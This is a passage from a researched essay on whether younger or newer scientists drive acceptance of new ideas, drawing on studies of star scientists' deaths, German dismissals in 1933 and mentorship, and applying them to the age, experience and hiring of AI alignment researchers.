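Here i, e and r are the numbers of people who enter, leave and remain, each divided by the field's starting size, and R is the field's final size divided by its starting size. The shares of people who accept the theory among those who enter and leave are φᵢ and φₑ, and δ is the change in that share among those who remain.

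Suppose a field has 100 scientists, 20 of whom accept a theory. Over five years, ten opponents leave and 40 people join, 32 of whom accept it. Of the 90 who remain from the original group, 18 convert. Acceptance rises from 20 per cent to 70 out of 130, or about 54 per cent. The three terms on the right are 0.24, 0.02 and 0.18. Dividing each by R, which is 1.3, gives the contributions to the rise: 18.5 percentage points from newcomers, 1.5 from departures and 13.8 from conversions. Departures added little, even though everyone who left was an opponent, because most of the field opposed the theory anyway.

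Sobchuk and Beheim used the method on novels, whose authors can be easier to assign to a generation than the large teams behind many scientific papers. They analysed the topics of 23,162 works of fiction published between 1850 and 1940 by 6,177 authors. On average, new authors accounted for 38.4 per cent of the combined effects on a topic's popularity, changes by existing authors for 43 per cent, and authors' departures for 18.5 per cent. Departures mattered less than arrivals partly because writers tend to start at similar ages but stop at very different ones.

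Beheim had earlier found a different pattern for an opening move in the board game Go, where players changed their own habits and turnover among players mattered little. He and Sobchuk suggest that feedback explains the contrast. A Go player with a bad opening soon starts losing, while a novelist can ignore poor sales and hostile reviews for decades. Beheim and Sobchuk expect science to fall between Go and fiction.

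This may be the most useful idea here for alignment, though nobody has yet tested it on scientific careers. Researchers who measure whether a training method reduces a specific bad behaviour get results quickly and should change their minds about as readily as the geologists did. Researchers who disagree about how to control systems far more capable than people may wait years for decisive evidence, so opinion there would shift mainly through recruitment. An approach that attracts many newcomers could become dominant without persuading anyone who worked on the alternatives, even if it was not the best. Studies of what happens after a leading scientist dies address the further question of whether established leaders keep newcomers out.

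### Birth order

In *Born to Rebel* (1996), the historian of science Frank Sulloway concluded that birth order predicted who accepted radical theories better than age did. He used data on thousands of scientists in more than two dozen controversies, from the Copernican revolution onwards. He argued that firstborn children tend to identify with their parents and later with authority, while their younger siblings find a place in the family by being different. On this theory, an old scientist with older siblings could be more open to Darwin's ideas than a young firstborn.

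If Sulloway was right, studies of age have been measuring a secondary cause. But his results depended on many judgments about which theories were radical and who had supported them. Frederic Townsend reported that he could not reproduce important parts of the research. Sulloway rejected the criticism, and the journal *Politics and the Life Sciences* published the exchange only in 2004, after years of argument. Later studies with much larger samples have found that birth order makes very little difference to personality. Sulloway's figures are therefore weak evidence until someone repeats the work with independently collected data.

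### Senior researchers and a new field

Planck's principle has some support. The last opponents of evolution do seem to have been older, and so were the economic historians who did not use cliometrics. Wray therefore goes too far in calling the principle a myth, as Fischer reports he does. But age only weakly predicted acceptance in those cases, and the first supporters of two controversial theories tended to be older. A funder therefore has little evidence for turning down a 55-year-old professor on the assumption that she will resist alignment's ideas. It would be better to ask her which of those ideas she finds convincing, and what would change her mind about the others.

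The history of alignment only partly fits Messeri's account. If supporting a disreputable idea is safest for people with permanent posts, professors should have been prominent among the founders, but many founders were students or people outside universities. They may have been safe because they had no position in an established discipline to lose. Junior academics in computer science departments would have risked the most. That risk has fallen as alignment has become respectable, so many young people would be joining now even if they were no better than their elders at recognising the problem. Surveys comparing sympathy for alignment among machine-learning researchers with different levels of experience are a more direct test of who finds its arguments convincing.

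The comparison with geology fits machine-learning professors better than physicists. Geologists who accepted plate tectonics stayed in their field and could still use most of what they knew about rocks. Machine-learning professors who take up alignment can still use their knowledge of how AI systems work, but a physicist has to learn a new subject as well as accept its arguments.

Senior recruits may also help ideas spread. *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, a study of biomedical research, found that scientists close to an innovator in the professional network were most likely to adopt the ideas of young innovators, while those further away were most likely to adopt those of mid-career innovators. If alignment is similar, young researchers will find it easier to persuade one another than to persuade the machine-learning engineers who would have to put their ideas into practice.

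## What happens when senior scientists disappear

If a field full of powerful older professors is slow to take up new ideas, the professors aren't necessarily the cause. The field may have run out of good problems, so that few newcomers join and the older members stay in charge. Similarly, students of eminent professors tend to do well, but this may be partly because eminent professors can choose the best students.

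Sudden losses come closer to showing cause and effect because they don't result from how a subfield or a group of students was doing. Examples include a biologist's fatal heart attack and the Nazi government's dismissal of mathematicians. If the subfield or students then fare differently from similar ones that lost nobody, the loss is the most likely reason. A death is also easier to date than the gradual effects of ending mandatory retirement.

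### Subfields after a star dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61, and about 41 per cent died suddenly. They came from a group of 12,935 scientists, about 5 per cent of the profession, who stood out for their funding, citations, patents or honours.

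The study grouped papers into subfields by their content rather than by citations or collaborations, which a star can influence. It used an algorithm from PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, that compares papers' titles, abstracts and subject keywords. Each paper that a star published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life defined one subfield, made up of the articles most similar to it. For example, a 1998 paper by the biologist Ira Herskowitz on how yeast forms spores had 72 related articles. The 452 stars had 3,076 of these narrow subfields in total.

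For comparison, the economists looked for papers from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, whose senior author was a star of similar age who had not died. One match for Herskowitz's paper was a study of hepatitis C by Alan Perelson, a biophysicist who had received his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz. By the year of the death, the two groups of subfields averaged 76 and 77 articles, and their output had followed the same trend.

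The effect of a death is then

(papers after ÷ papers before, where the star died) ÷ (papers after ÷ papers before, where the star lived) − 1.

The "surge" of new contributions that the study describes after a star's death is largely a slower decline. In the raw data, activity peaked about two years before the death and then fell, both in subfields where the star died and in those where the star lived. But papers by scientists who had never published with the star fell more slowly where the star had died. Suppose these non-collaborators wrote ten papers a year in each kind of subfield beforehand, and afterwards wrote 7.6 where the star died and 7 where the star lived. The effect would be 7.6/7 − 1, or about 8.6 per cent, even though output fell in both. The numbers of papers are invented, but 8.6 per cent is the study's actual estimate.

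Papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent, without counting the star's own. Co-authors had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so the two effects together imply a change of

0.11 × (−20.7) + 0.89 × 8.6 = 5.4 per cent.

The study's direct estimate of the change for all authors is 5.2 per cent, which is too imprecise to rule out no change. The evidence is clearer that different people were now writing the papers. Both effects grew over the following years, and grants showed the same pattern.

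The additional papers were also unusually influential. The table shows the study's estimates converted to percentages, with each paper ranked by citations against all biomedical papers from the same year.

| Citation rank | Change in non-collaborators' papers |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
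| Top 1 per cent | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The last has a wide margin of error, from about 17 to 61 per cent, but even its lower end is well above the average effect.

The new papers addressed the subfield's central topics but drew on different and more recent literature. The number of papers that cited nothing from within the subfield rose by about 14 per cent, while the number that cited earlier work in it did not rise. However, the new papers did not score especially high on the disruption index, and Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019) reports that Azoulay regards the changes as normal science in Kuhn's sense. The best-known modern test of Planck's principle is therefore little evidence of how a field acquires a new paradigm, and even less of how it acquires its first.

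It doesn't show that the young replace the old either. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield while the star was alive, but they were "not necessarily novice scientists". Only about 1 per cent of the articles came from authors publishing their first paper of any kind. So the entrants had little time in the field, whatever their chronological age.

The stars' ages at death also fit poorly with Planck's claim. If scientists obstruct new ideas more as they grow old, the deaths of the oldest stars should have helped newcomers most. Instead, the stars who died younger accounted for most of the effect, which was small and uncertain for the older ones. Perhaps the oldest stars were already losing influence in their subfields. But the result fits the view that a leader's dominance deters outsiders, and a scientist can be dominant at 50.

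The deaths did not produce more science overall. The newcomers published no more in total than comparable scientists, so their papers in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Nobody knows whether that work would have been as good. In the working-paper version, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) concluded that stars tend to hold on to their positions "a bit too long". In the 2019 article, they were more cautious and called the implications for social welfare ambiguous.

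### What kept outsiders away

Few of these stars were in a position to keep rivals out by controlling grants or journals. Only three of the 452 had served on a National Institutes of Health grant panel in the five years before they died, and only three had edited a journal.

The stars' reputation alone seems to have been enough to deter outsiders. After the death of a star with above-median citations, non-collaborators' papers rose by about 13 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for less-cited stars. For funding, the increases were 18 and 1 per cent. An outsider with a new approach may have decided that challenging the leading authority was not worth the trouble, even if the authority would have done nothing to stop it.

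The star's collaborators could also keep others out of a subfield after the death. Azoulay and colleagues found that, among the more highly cited stars, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 14 per cent where few of the star's co-authors had served on grant panels. Where more had, the estimate was a 7 per cent fall, but it was uncertain enough that the true change could have been a moderate rise. Non-collaborators also entered less where the co-authors held more of the subfield's funding.

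The remaining barrier was apparently coherence, meaning how closely a subfield's papers resembled one another. After the leader had gone, entry by outsiders rose by about 22 per cent in the less coherent subfields and 7 per cent in the more coherent ones.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result. Even if a star's death is a matter of chance, subfields with famous leaders differ from others in many ways besides their leaders' fame. The differences by coherence were also not statistically significant, although all three of the study's measures pointed in the same direction.

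### What co-authors lose

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin, 2010) followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly. Weighted by journal standing, the co-authors' output fell by 5 to 8 per cent after the deaths and did not recover.

In a 2008 working paper, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 star scientists who died at 67 or younger, and their 5,267 co-authors on the faculties of American medical schools. After a star died, the co-authors' output fell by about 8 per cent compared with that of similar scientists whose star collaborator had lived. The loss was still about 5 per cent when papers written with the star were left out, so most of it came from work in which the star had no direct part.

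The loss in output grew over time and became statistically clear only after three or four years, whereas grief or an interrupted project would have hurt output most at first. Most of the collaborations were also long over, as an average of nine years had passed since the last joint paper.

The more likely explanation is that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas. Co-authors whose research topics overlapped most with the star's lost about 17 per cent of their output, and the others lost about 6 per cent. Co-authors of stars who had influence over grants did no worse than the rest, which counts against the theory that stars mainly supply money and connections. The evidence does not rule out other kinds of favour, such as a word with a journal editor.

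Co-authors early in their careers also lost more when a senior colleague died. The loss shrank with career age, and it was indistinguishable from zero for co-authors more than 25 years into their careers.

Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, studied how 63 unexpected deaths of star scientists between 1995 and 2008 affected the quality and quantity of their co-authors' work, using 9,263 pairs of scientists. They measured the intellectual distance between two scientists by the journals they published in, treating two journals as close if they cited similar literature. After a star died, only intellectually close co-authors produced significantly fewer high-quality papers. The total number of papers fell more among the closest and the most distant co-authors than among those in between.

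Their explanation is that a close colleague passes on deep knowledge of the subject, while a distant one supplies skills that are hard to replace. If d is the distance between two scientists, from 0 to 1, the loss is

L(d) = w₁(1 − d)^α + w₂d^β,

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of shared knowledge and complementary skills. If α and β are both 2, w₁ is 0.6 and w₂ is 0.4, the loss is 0.60 for the closest pair, 0.40 for the most distant and only 0.24 at a distance of 0.6. For quality, w₂ would be close to zero, so the loss would simply shrink with distance. The result for distant partners is less secure, because one way of estimating it gave a gain instead of a loss, which Si and Wang attribute to the statistical model.

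If this holds outside biomedicine, an eminent physicist who advises an alignment project from a distance may help it get more done without improving its best work. The physicist would first have to learn the subject.

### Students and professors in Nazi Germany

Studies of co-authors leave out most students. The effect of losing a teacher is clearest in Germany, where a 1933 law removed people of Jewish descent and political opponents from public posts, including university chairs. Max Born, who had helped turn Heisenberg's idea into matrix mechanics, lost his position.

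Onozuka (2012), in *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果*, a Japanese review of one of the studies described below, explains why the dismissals make a useful experiment. In 1933 and 1934, the government dismissed between 13 and 18 per cent of the university researchers in the data. Some departments lost more than half their members, while others in the same university lost none. Most researchers had not known which colleagues had a Jewish grandparent, so those dismissed had probably worked on much the same terms as everyone else.

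Waldinger (2010), in *Quality matters*, used the dismissal of mathematics professors to measure how the quality of a department affects its doctoral students. Waldinger found that raising it by one standard deviation (a typical difference between departments) had these effects:

| Outcome for a doctoral student | Change |
|---|---|
| Publishing the dissertation in a top journal | +13 percentage points |
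| Becoming a full professor | +10 percentage points |
| Receiving at least one citation in a lifetime | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | +6.3 |

These effects were large and lasted well beyond the doctorate. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), about 18 per cent of German mathematics professors lost their posts, and students whose supervisors had been highly cited suffered most.

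The design is imperfect because departments that lost many professors may also have suffered in other ways, such as political interference or the departure of promising students. But it avoids the usual problem that good students choose good supervisors, because these students could not have known which professors the government would remove.

The professors who stayed behind were much less affected. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2012) followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Those who lost colleagues in their department were no less productive afterwards, even if the colleagues had been outstanding. Another version of the paper reports that the quality of a professor's co-authors did matter, wherever the co-authors worked. It suggests that the local department matters more to young researchers because they do not yet belong to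 a network outside it.

This agrees well with the evidence from American biomedicine half a century later. There too, co-authors at the star's institution lost no more than those elsewhere, and younger co-authors lost more than older ones.

The dismissals did lower the productivity of departments as a whole. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2012) compares them with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 per cent of a department's scientists lowered its productivity by about 0.21 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10 per cent of its facilities lowered it by about 0.05. The loss of scientists also had lasting effects. This is compatible with the finding about colleagues, because a department produces less when members leave even if those who remain work as well as before.

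### Supervisors and students today

Recent studies of mentors cover far more people, but they mostly report associations. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026) finds that students of early-career supervisors publish more in the five years after their doctorate than students of mid- or late-career supervisors. The difference holds across disciplines and after adjusting for the supervisor's own publication record.

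Results on the disruption index are more mixed. High-scoring students did better when their supervisors were mid-career or late-career, while low-scoring students did better when their supervisors were early-career. Older supervisors may help exceptional students do more original work, or exceptional students may seek out older supervisors. The index's other problems also apply here. Still, the results don't suggest that only professors near retirement can train researchers, which is encouraging for a field whose most experienced members are in their thirties and forties.

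Scientists can also rely on a good mentor for too long. *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022) finds that those who keep publishing with their supervisor after the doctorate tend to have less academic success later. The paper suggests that the continued relationship may do harm, but the link may also arise because weaker researchers rely on their supervisors for longer.

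*Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (2022) discusses the chaperone effect, in which scientists who have published in a journal with a senior mentor are better placed to lead a later paper there, especially in a prestigious journal. They may have learned from the mentor what a good paper looks like, or editors may trust people they already know. If editors do favor people they know, a mentor's help to a student also disadvantages an equally good outsider who has no such mentor.

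### Blocking rivals and training successors

The results of these natural experiments look contradictory only if senior scientists must affect everyone in the same way.

| People affected | What happened after the loss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists who had never worked with the star | More papers in the star's subfield, no change in total output | Azoulay and colleagues (2019) |
| The star's co-authors | Lasting fall in output | Azoulay and colleagues (2010) |
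| Doctoral students | Worse publications and careers | Waldinger (2010) |
| Professors in the same department | No measurable effect | Waldinger (2012) |

An established leader can teach students and give colleagues ideas while discouraging outsiders from bringing in different ones. A leader's success may cause both effects, since the most cited scientists deterred the most outsiders and their deaths seemed to hurt co-authors most.

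When a star died, the star's former students did not suffer more than other co-authors, which appears to conflict with the importance of mentors. But former students made up only about 8 per cent of the co-authors, and all of them had already finished their training and obtained faculty posts, whereas Waldinger's students lost their professors while still in training.

Losing a mentor makes a student a worse researcher for decades, whereas a star who deters outsiders mostly changes where they work. Outsiders who entered a subfield after its star died did not publish more in total. The star may also have kept some highly cited papers out of the subfield, which could be a serious loss if the subfield's problems matter more than those the outsiders worked on instead, as many people think alignment's do.

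### A field with few leaders

None of these studies covers a field that started with few leaders. German mathematics in 1933 was among the strongest in the world, and American biomedicine had thousands of star scientists. Losing one leader from such a field may have quite different effects from adding one to a new field.

A simple model shows why the number of leaders matters. Suppose that each leader can train k newcomers, that training one of them is worth t to the field, and that each leader costs the field b by deterring outsiders. With L leaders and N newcomers, the total benefit is

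t × (the smaller of kL and N) − bL.

While some newcomers still lack a mentor, another leader adds kt − b, where k is the number of newcomers a leader can train, t is the value of training each one, and b is the value of the outsiders a leader deters. Once every newcomer has a mentor, another leader only subtracts b. If there are 100 newcomers and each leader can train five, the first 20 leaders help as long as training five researchers is worth more than the outsiders one leader deters, but the 21st does harm because no newcomers are left to train.

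A fast-growing field is much more likely to be short of mentors. The earlier growth formula gives about ten times as many newcomers per experienced member at 25 per cent yearly growth as at 2 per cent. An extra mentor should therefore be highly valuable in alignment, where employers and training programmes already report a shortage.

The model's weakest assumption is that every leader discourages outsiders equally. A field with three leaders may be more closed than one with thirty if everyone defers to the three. A lack of agreed methods may not keep a field open, either. In biomedicine, entry rose more after a star scientist's death in the less coherent subfields, which suggests that a dominant figure can deter outsiders even where there is little consensus to defend. A few well-known founders could have the same effect in alignment.

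Some gatekeeping may even be useful at the start. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that it could help a new field build on shared assumptions and methods, and that the prospect of shaping a field might encourage people to take risks, but they had no data to test either idea. Early agreement could also entrench the wrong assumptions in a field that has not yet found the right ones, so this argument is weaker for alignment than for a new specialty within an established science.

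While a field has few experienced people, the training senior scientists give would probably matter more than the newcomers they might keep out. The biomedical evidence, though uncertain, suggests that entry was weakest where a star's collaborators had served on grant panels. An alignment funder worried about this could pay senior researchers to supervise students, and include people from outside their circle on grant panels so that mentors don't decide who else gets in.

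## Surveys and interviews on age and experience in alignment

The best figures on the ages of alignment researchers come from a survey run in spring 2024 by AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that most of the sample of about 125 researchers were under 30. About three-quarters had worked on alignment for more than a year, but only about 40 per cent for two years or more. Even so, 18 per cent were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation.

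AE Studio recruited almost all of its respondents by posting on two online forums, and promised to donate $40 for each eligible respondent. One reader, who had abandoned the questionnaire partway through, doubted that the respondents were what most people mean by alignment researchers. The reader expected them to be junior people whose time was less valuable, and suspected that some of the organisations they led were small and informal. Berg and colleagues replied that about 80 per cent of the respondents had funding and that their employers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They added that $40 for a 15-minute survey is $160 an hour, which should have made it worth most people's time.

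This only partly answers the objection. One employee is enough to put OpenAI on the list, and the funding could be a small grant to a beginner. Of 93 eligible respondents, 63 sent their $40 to AI Safety Camp or MATS, two programmes that train newcomers. Many of them may have been recent trainees, who would be especially likely to choose those two, though they may simply have thought training was a good use of money.

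AE Studio's sample may well have contained too many newcomers, judging by a rough comparison with the field's growth. About 60 per cent of the sample were in their first two years. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts technical AI safety at about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 600 in 2025, or growth of about 26 per cent a year. If the field grew steadily at that rate and hardly anyone left, about 37 per cent of researchers would be in their first two years, by the growth formula given earlier. The share would reach 60 per cent only if about a fifth of researchers left every year.

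The field is inexperienced even without them. Including non-technical work, the estimated workforce grew from 400 to 1,100, so at least 64 per cent of its members had joined within three years. Some of this growth may reflect better counting, because readers were still pointing out organisations that the list had missed.

Newcomers to the field are not necessarily young. The number of safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences rose from 101 in 2023 to 744 in 2025, and established researchers who changed topic may have written many of them. But training programmes bring in many junior people. AI safety research fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, about twice the field's estimated workforce a year earlier. At MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, 48 per cent of the 63 participants in winter 2023–24 were still studying for a degree, and 10 per cent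 had a doctorate.

MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's admissions, covers applicants' education but not their ages. One part of it, *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, reports that the share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20 to 28 per cent over four cohorts, then fell to 8 per cent for summer 2026. The fall is suspicious because the education levels for that last cohort add up to only 75 per cent. The earlier cohorts suggest that applicants were, if anything, becoming more qualified.

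Some people judge the field's age from effective altruism conferences, where many alignment researchers meet. A visitor to the Bay Area conference in February 2025 guessed that the average age was in the mid-20s, but respondents to the feedback survey had a mean age of 30 and a median of 29. This is a weak proxy for alignment because many people in effective altruism work on global health or animal welfare, and the figure covers only survey respondents. AE Studio also surveyed about 250 people in effective altruism who did not work on alignment, and most were over 30, so the conference average may be too high for alignment researchers.

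### Sympathy for alignment among machine-learning researchers

The field may be young partly because younger researchers find its arguments more convincing. In summer 2022, AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, surveyed 738 machine-learning researchers. It asked how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and whether society should give AI safety research a higher priority. A later analysis found that researchers with five years' experience or less were more sympathetic to alignment and saw greater risks than more experienced researchers did.

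Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, reached the same conclusion after talking to more than 100 academics about AI safety. Neither his impression nor the survey shows that experience makes people resistant. The survey analysis compared one characteristic at a time, and sympathy was also higher among people who had thought a lot about advanced AI or had taken their first degree in North America. If junior researchers were more likely to belong to either group, that could explain some of the difference. Many senior researchers may also never have heard the arguments. In a separate set of interviews with nearly 100 AI researchers, only 39 per cent had heard of AI alignment.

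The difference could also be generational. Someone with five years' experience in 2022 had entered the field around 2017, when people were already debating the risks of advanced AI. Asking the same questions in 2026 would help distinguish the two explanations. If those researchers kept the views they started with, the dividing line should now be at about nine years of experience. If sympathy fades as people become established, it should still be near five.

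The result is consistent with the evidence from geology, where senior scientists were the first to support a disreputable theory, because answering a survey carries none of the risk of doing so in print. A junior machine-learning researcher in 2022 might have sympathised with alignment and still avoided working on it.

Another problem is who answers such surveys. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, one researcher who ignored an invitation to AI Impacts' 2023 survey said the respondents were likely to be more junior, because junior people get fewer emails, or people keen to have their voices heard. Too many junior respondents would distort the overall result but not a comparison of juniors with seniors. That comparison would be skewed if the few seniors who replied held unusually strong views.

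The 2022 data are now old, and no newer survey found so far repeats the comparison by experience. The largest recent survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take part in summer 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk and 4 per cent named alignment or control. The survey tested for differences by gender, sector and several opinions, such as optimism about AI, but not by age or experience.

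The 3 per cent figure is also a poor measure of sympathy for alignment, because a researcher who worries most about misinformation may still think alignment deserves more work. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, 38 to 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on the question's wording.

### What employers say they lack

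Late in 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose their organisations, which included AI companies, think tanks, funders, government bodies and independent safety organisations. Most of the interviews were about technical work.

The interviewees' main complaint was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring falls, so even a well-funded organisation may be unable to take on beginners. It then hires only people who need little supervision. Because a bad hire would waste scarce supervision, it also relies heavily on recommendations from people it trusts who have worked with the applicant. As a result, many talented juniors can't get the training that would make them employable.

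MATS describes research taste as perhaps the most essential skill, and the hardest to cultivate. MATS's definition also includes scoping a project sensibly and setting priorities without constant guidance. Some organisations complained that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell whether someone has this independence or does well only under close supervision.

Experienced engineers also got more out of AI tools. They could recognise badly designed AI-written code and tell the AI what to fix, while juniors often accepted the code and later had to rewrite it. Interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. The relevant experience is in software, so a 45-year-old engineer who has just arrived from another industry already has it. However, the tools have changed quickly since the interviews and may come to catch more of these mistakes.

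Most technical employers still wanted people who could quickly carry out experiments on an existing research agenda. But a majority expected people who create new research paradigms to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work. MATS told a reader that it had not systematically checked the forecasts in a similar 2024 report, but its impression was that they had been roughly right.

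The shortage of supervisors is probably real, since one is likely in a field that has nearly tripled in three years. An April 2026 review of the field's hiring reports also found senior researchers scarce, although it relied partly on the MATS interviews. It added that even grantmakers, who help decide which researchers get funding, are often hired with little professional experience.

By its own figures, MATS had 20 mentors for 63 participants in winter 2023–24 and about 100 for 120 by 2026. People who will advise one or two fellows for a few months therefore seem much easier to find than people who can manage junior staff all year.

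These interviews can show what employers want, but not whether experienced people do better research. Employers in most industries would like someone else to have trained their staff. An organisation that trains a beginner pays for the training and may then lose that person to a competitor, so it could reasonably prefer experienced applicants even if beginners had better ideas in the long run. MATS also did not report how many interviewees held each view, and one person conducted and interpreted all the interviews. MATS is itself a training programme, so it has an interest in concluding that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring.

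### Experienced people trying to enter

Experienced professionals can find it hard to enter AI safety, despite the apparent shortage of senior people. In interviews published in 2026, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in other fields called the move their most complicated career change. They had worked in technology, policy, law, consulting, operations and communications. The researchers also spoke to people who hire for AI safety organisations.

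One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Several applicants had interviewers who were early in their own careers or had little idea how to assess the work in question. Five people on the hiring side described questions about an applicant's values that really tested familiarity with the community, such as which events the applicant had attended. Several people told a public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience that former government employees are too rigid for AI safety, though much of the specialist's career had involved new problems with too little information.

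At least three of the professionals had left stable, well-paid jobs to make the move. Seven eventually could no longer justify the effort, and five focused on building something of their own.

Employers had reasons for caution. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Another found that people with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background did well. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on the same problem, so the group probably left out people who had found the move easy. Few seem to have been applying for technical research jobs, where MATS found the shortage of supervisors.

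"Senior" means different things in the two sets of interviews, so they conflict less than they appear to. The professionals have a high career age. The employers mostly want people who already know alignment well enough to work alone and teach others, which also takes time in the field. A lawyer with 20 years' practice may at first need nearly as much help with alignment as a new graduate, and the people who could give that help are already busy.

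Recommendations also favour people who are already known in the field. A 24-year-old who has finished a fellowship can get a reference from a mentor whom employers know, while a 45-year-old physicist may have references only from other physicists. In MATS's admissions, a reference from an AI safety organisation predicted admission more strongly than any other type of reference. It was only modestly related to how well mentors later rated the fellow, and other information in the application accounted for most of that relation. Hiring through such references could keep the field younger than it would be if employers could judge outside experience accurately.

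A funder could test this cheaply by paying for short work trials of experienced applicants who lack a reference from inside the field. Some organisations that MATS interviewed suggested four-week trials, which would let them see four to five times as many candidates.

### Whether experienced researchers do better work

No study found so far measures how the quality of alignment research varies with the researcher's age. The nearest evidence is MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, which compares mentors' ratings of MATS fellows with information from the fellows' applications. Mentors rated the fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. The application data included education, a coding test and, for the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores for research independence and publication record. No application feature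 strongly predicted the ratings in all three cohorts.

| Cohort | Fellows | Variation in ratings that the application data explain |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 8% |
| 8 | 67 | 34% |
| 9 | 55 | 26% |

Even these percentages are probably too high. If k predictors are unrelated to the ratings of n people, a regression still explains k/(n − 1) of the variation on average. The first cohort had three to five predictors, depending on how one counts them, so chance would explain 5 to 9 per cent. The later cohorts had seven to nine, and chance would explain 11 to 17 per cent.

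Education is a poor proxy for age, and the comparison covers only admitted fellows. If MATS accepts applicants without a doctorate only when they are exceptional in other ways, fellows with and without doctorates could receive similar ratings even if research training helps a great deal. The same problem affects the coding test, which predicted admission but not mentors' ratings. The ratings may also be crude, because mentors who rated a fellow highly on one quality tended to rate them highly on the others.

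MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* examines which fellows published after the fellowship. In cohorts 8 and 9, reviewers' scores for an applicant's previous publications were the strongest single predictor. That slightly favours people with research experience, but only 10 of the 21 fellows in one sample and 13 of the 87 in the other had published anything afterwards. The latest cohort had only about six months to do so. Publication counts also don't measure quality, and people who have published before may simply be more inclined to publish again.

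MATS could run a better test if it also recorded each fellow's date of birth, years of research experience and years in alignment. Outside experts could then judge the fellows' work without knowing who wrote it. The test would still cover only people who had won a place, but it would be the first direct comparison of younger and older alignment researchers.

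## Whether alignment resembles the fields where the young did best

Quantum mechanics is useful evidence about alignment only if the two fields are alike in the ways that helped young physicists. The argument for young researchers also depends on the claim that alignment has no paradigm, which some alignment researchers dispute.

### Whether alignment has a paradigm

People who study agent foundations, a branch of alignment that tries to describe goal-directed systems mathematically, often call alignment preparadigmatic. According to *Pre-paradigmatic*, a page about research by a small group called Dovetail, the field has no generally accepted concepts, theories or methods. Its researchers do agree on a cluster of problems, and much of Dovetail's work is a search for good definitions. *There is no royal road to alignment*, an essay by a philosopher of science, adds that researchers cannot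 yet observe the technology whose dangers they want to prevent. The philosopher suspects that alignment is less unusual than it seems to people in the field, and sees no shortcut around building and testing models.

The best evidence for the label is that leading researchers disagree about what the problem is. A commenter on *The field of AI alignment*, a 2024 forum post, pointed out that the post linked to several lists of the field's core problems, all different. Paul Christiano, who once led the alignment team at OpenAI, had listed 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's list alone.

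Experiments on language models look much more like normal science. Researchers train a model, measure its behaviour on a safety benchmark, change the training and measure again. Anthropic has automated this loop with agents built from Claude Opus 4.8, one of its own language models. Each agent searches the literature, proposes a method for fixing one kind of misbehaviour, trains a model for about 30 minutes on a single GPU and checks the result against benchmarks. For an agent to check results this way, researchers must already have agreed on what counts as a solution, at least for that problem.

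Technical safety work now dominates the field. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field's research directions, classifies 67 per cent of events in 2005–2013 as foundations and strategy, but 6 per cent in 2024–2026, while technical safety rises to about 60 per cent. These figures depend on what the history counts as an event, and people can do the same kind of work without agreeing about its value.

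Some alignment researchers think their colleagues misunderstand the word "preparadigmatic". A common view in the field is that, without a paradigm, researchers should work hard to explain their own frameworks so that others can adopt them. But Kuhn wrote that paradigms win because they are "more successful than their competitors in solving a few problems" that practitioners consider acute. On this reading, a researcher should find out which problems the rival schools care about and solve one of them. A harsher complaint is that "preparadigmatic" has become an excuse for theories that predict nothing until AI is already out of control. Others doubt that Kuhn's scheme fits alignment, because he wrote mainly about sciences that try to understand nature, while alignment researchers want to build something safe and disagree mostly about how.

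One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly passes Kuhn's test. It trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It solved a problem that AI developers cared about and has become part of ordinary machine learning. But it works only if people can judge the answers, so it may fail for systems more capable than the raters. Even *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry*, an optimistic essay from about 2023, says it will not be enough for such systems.

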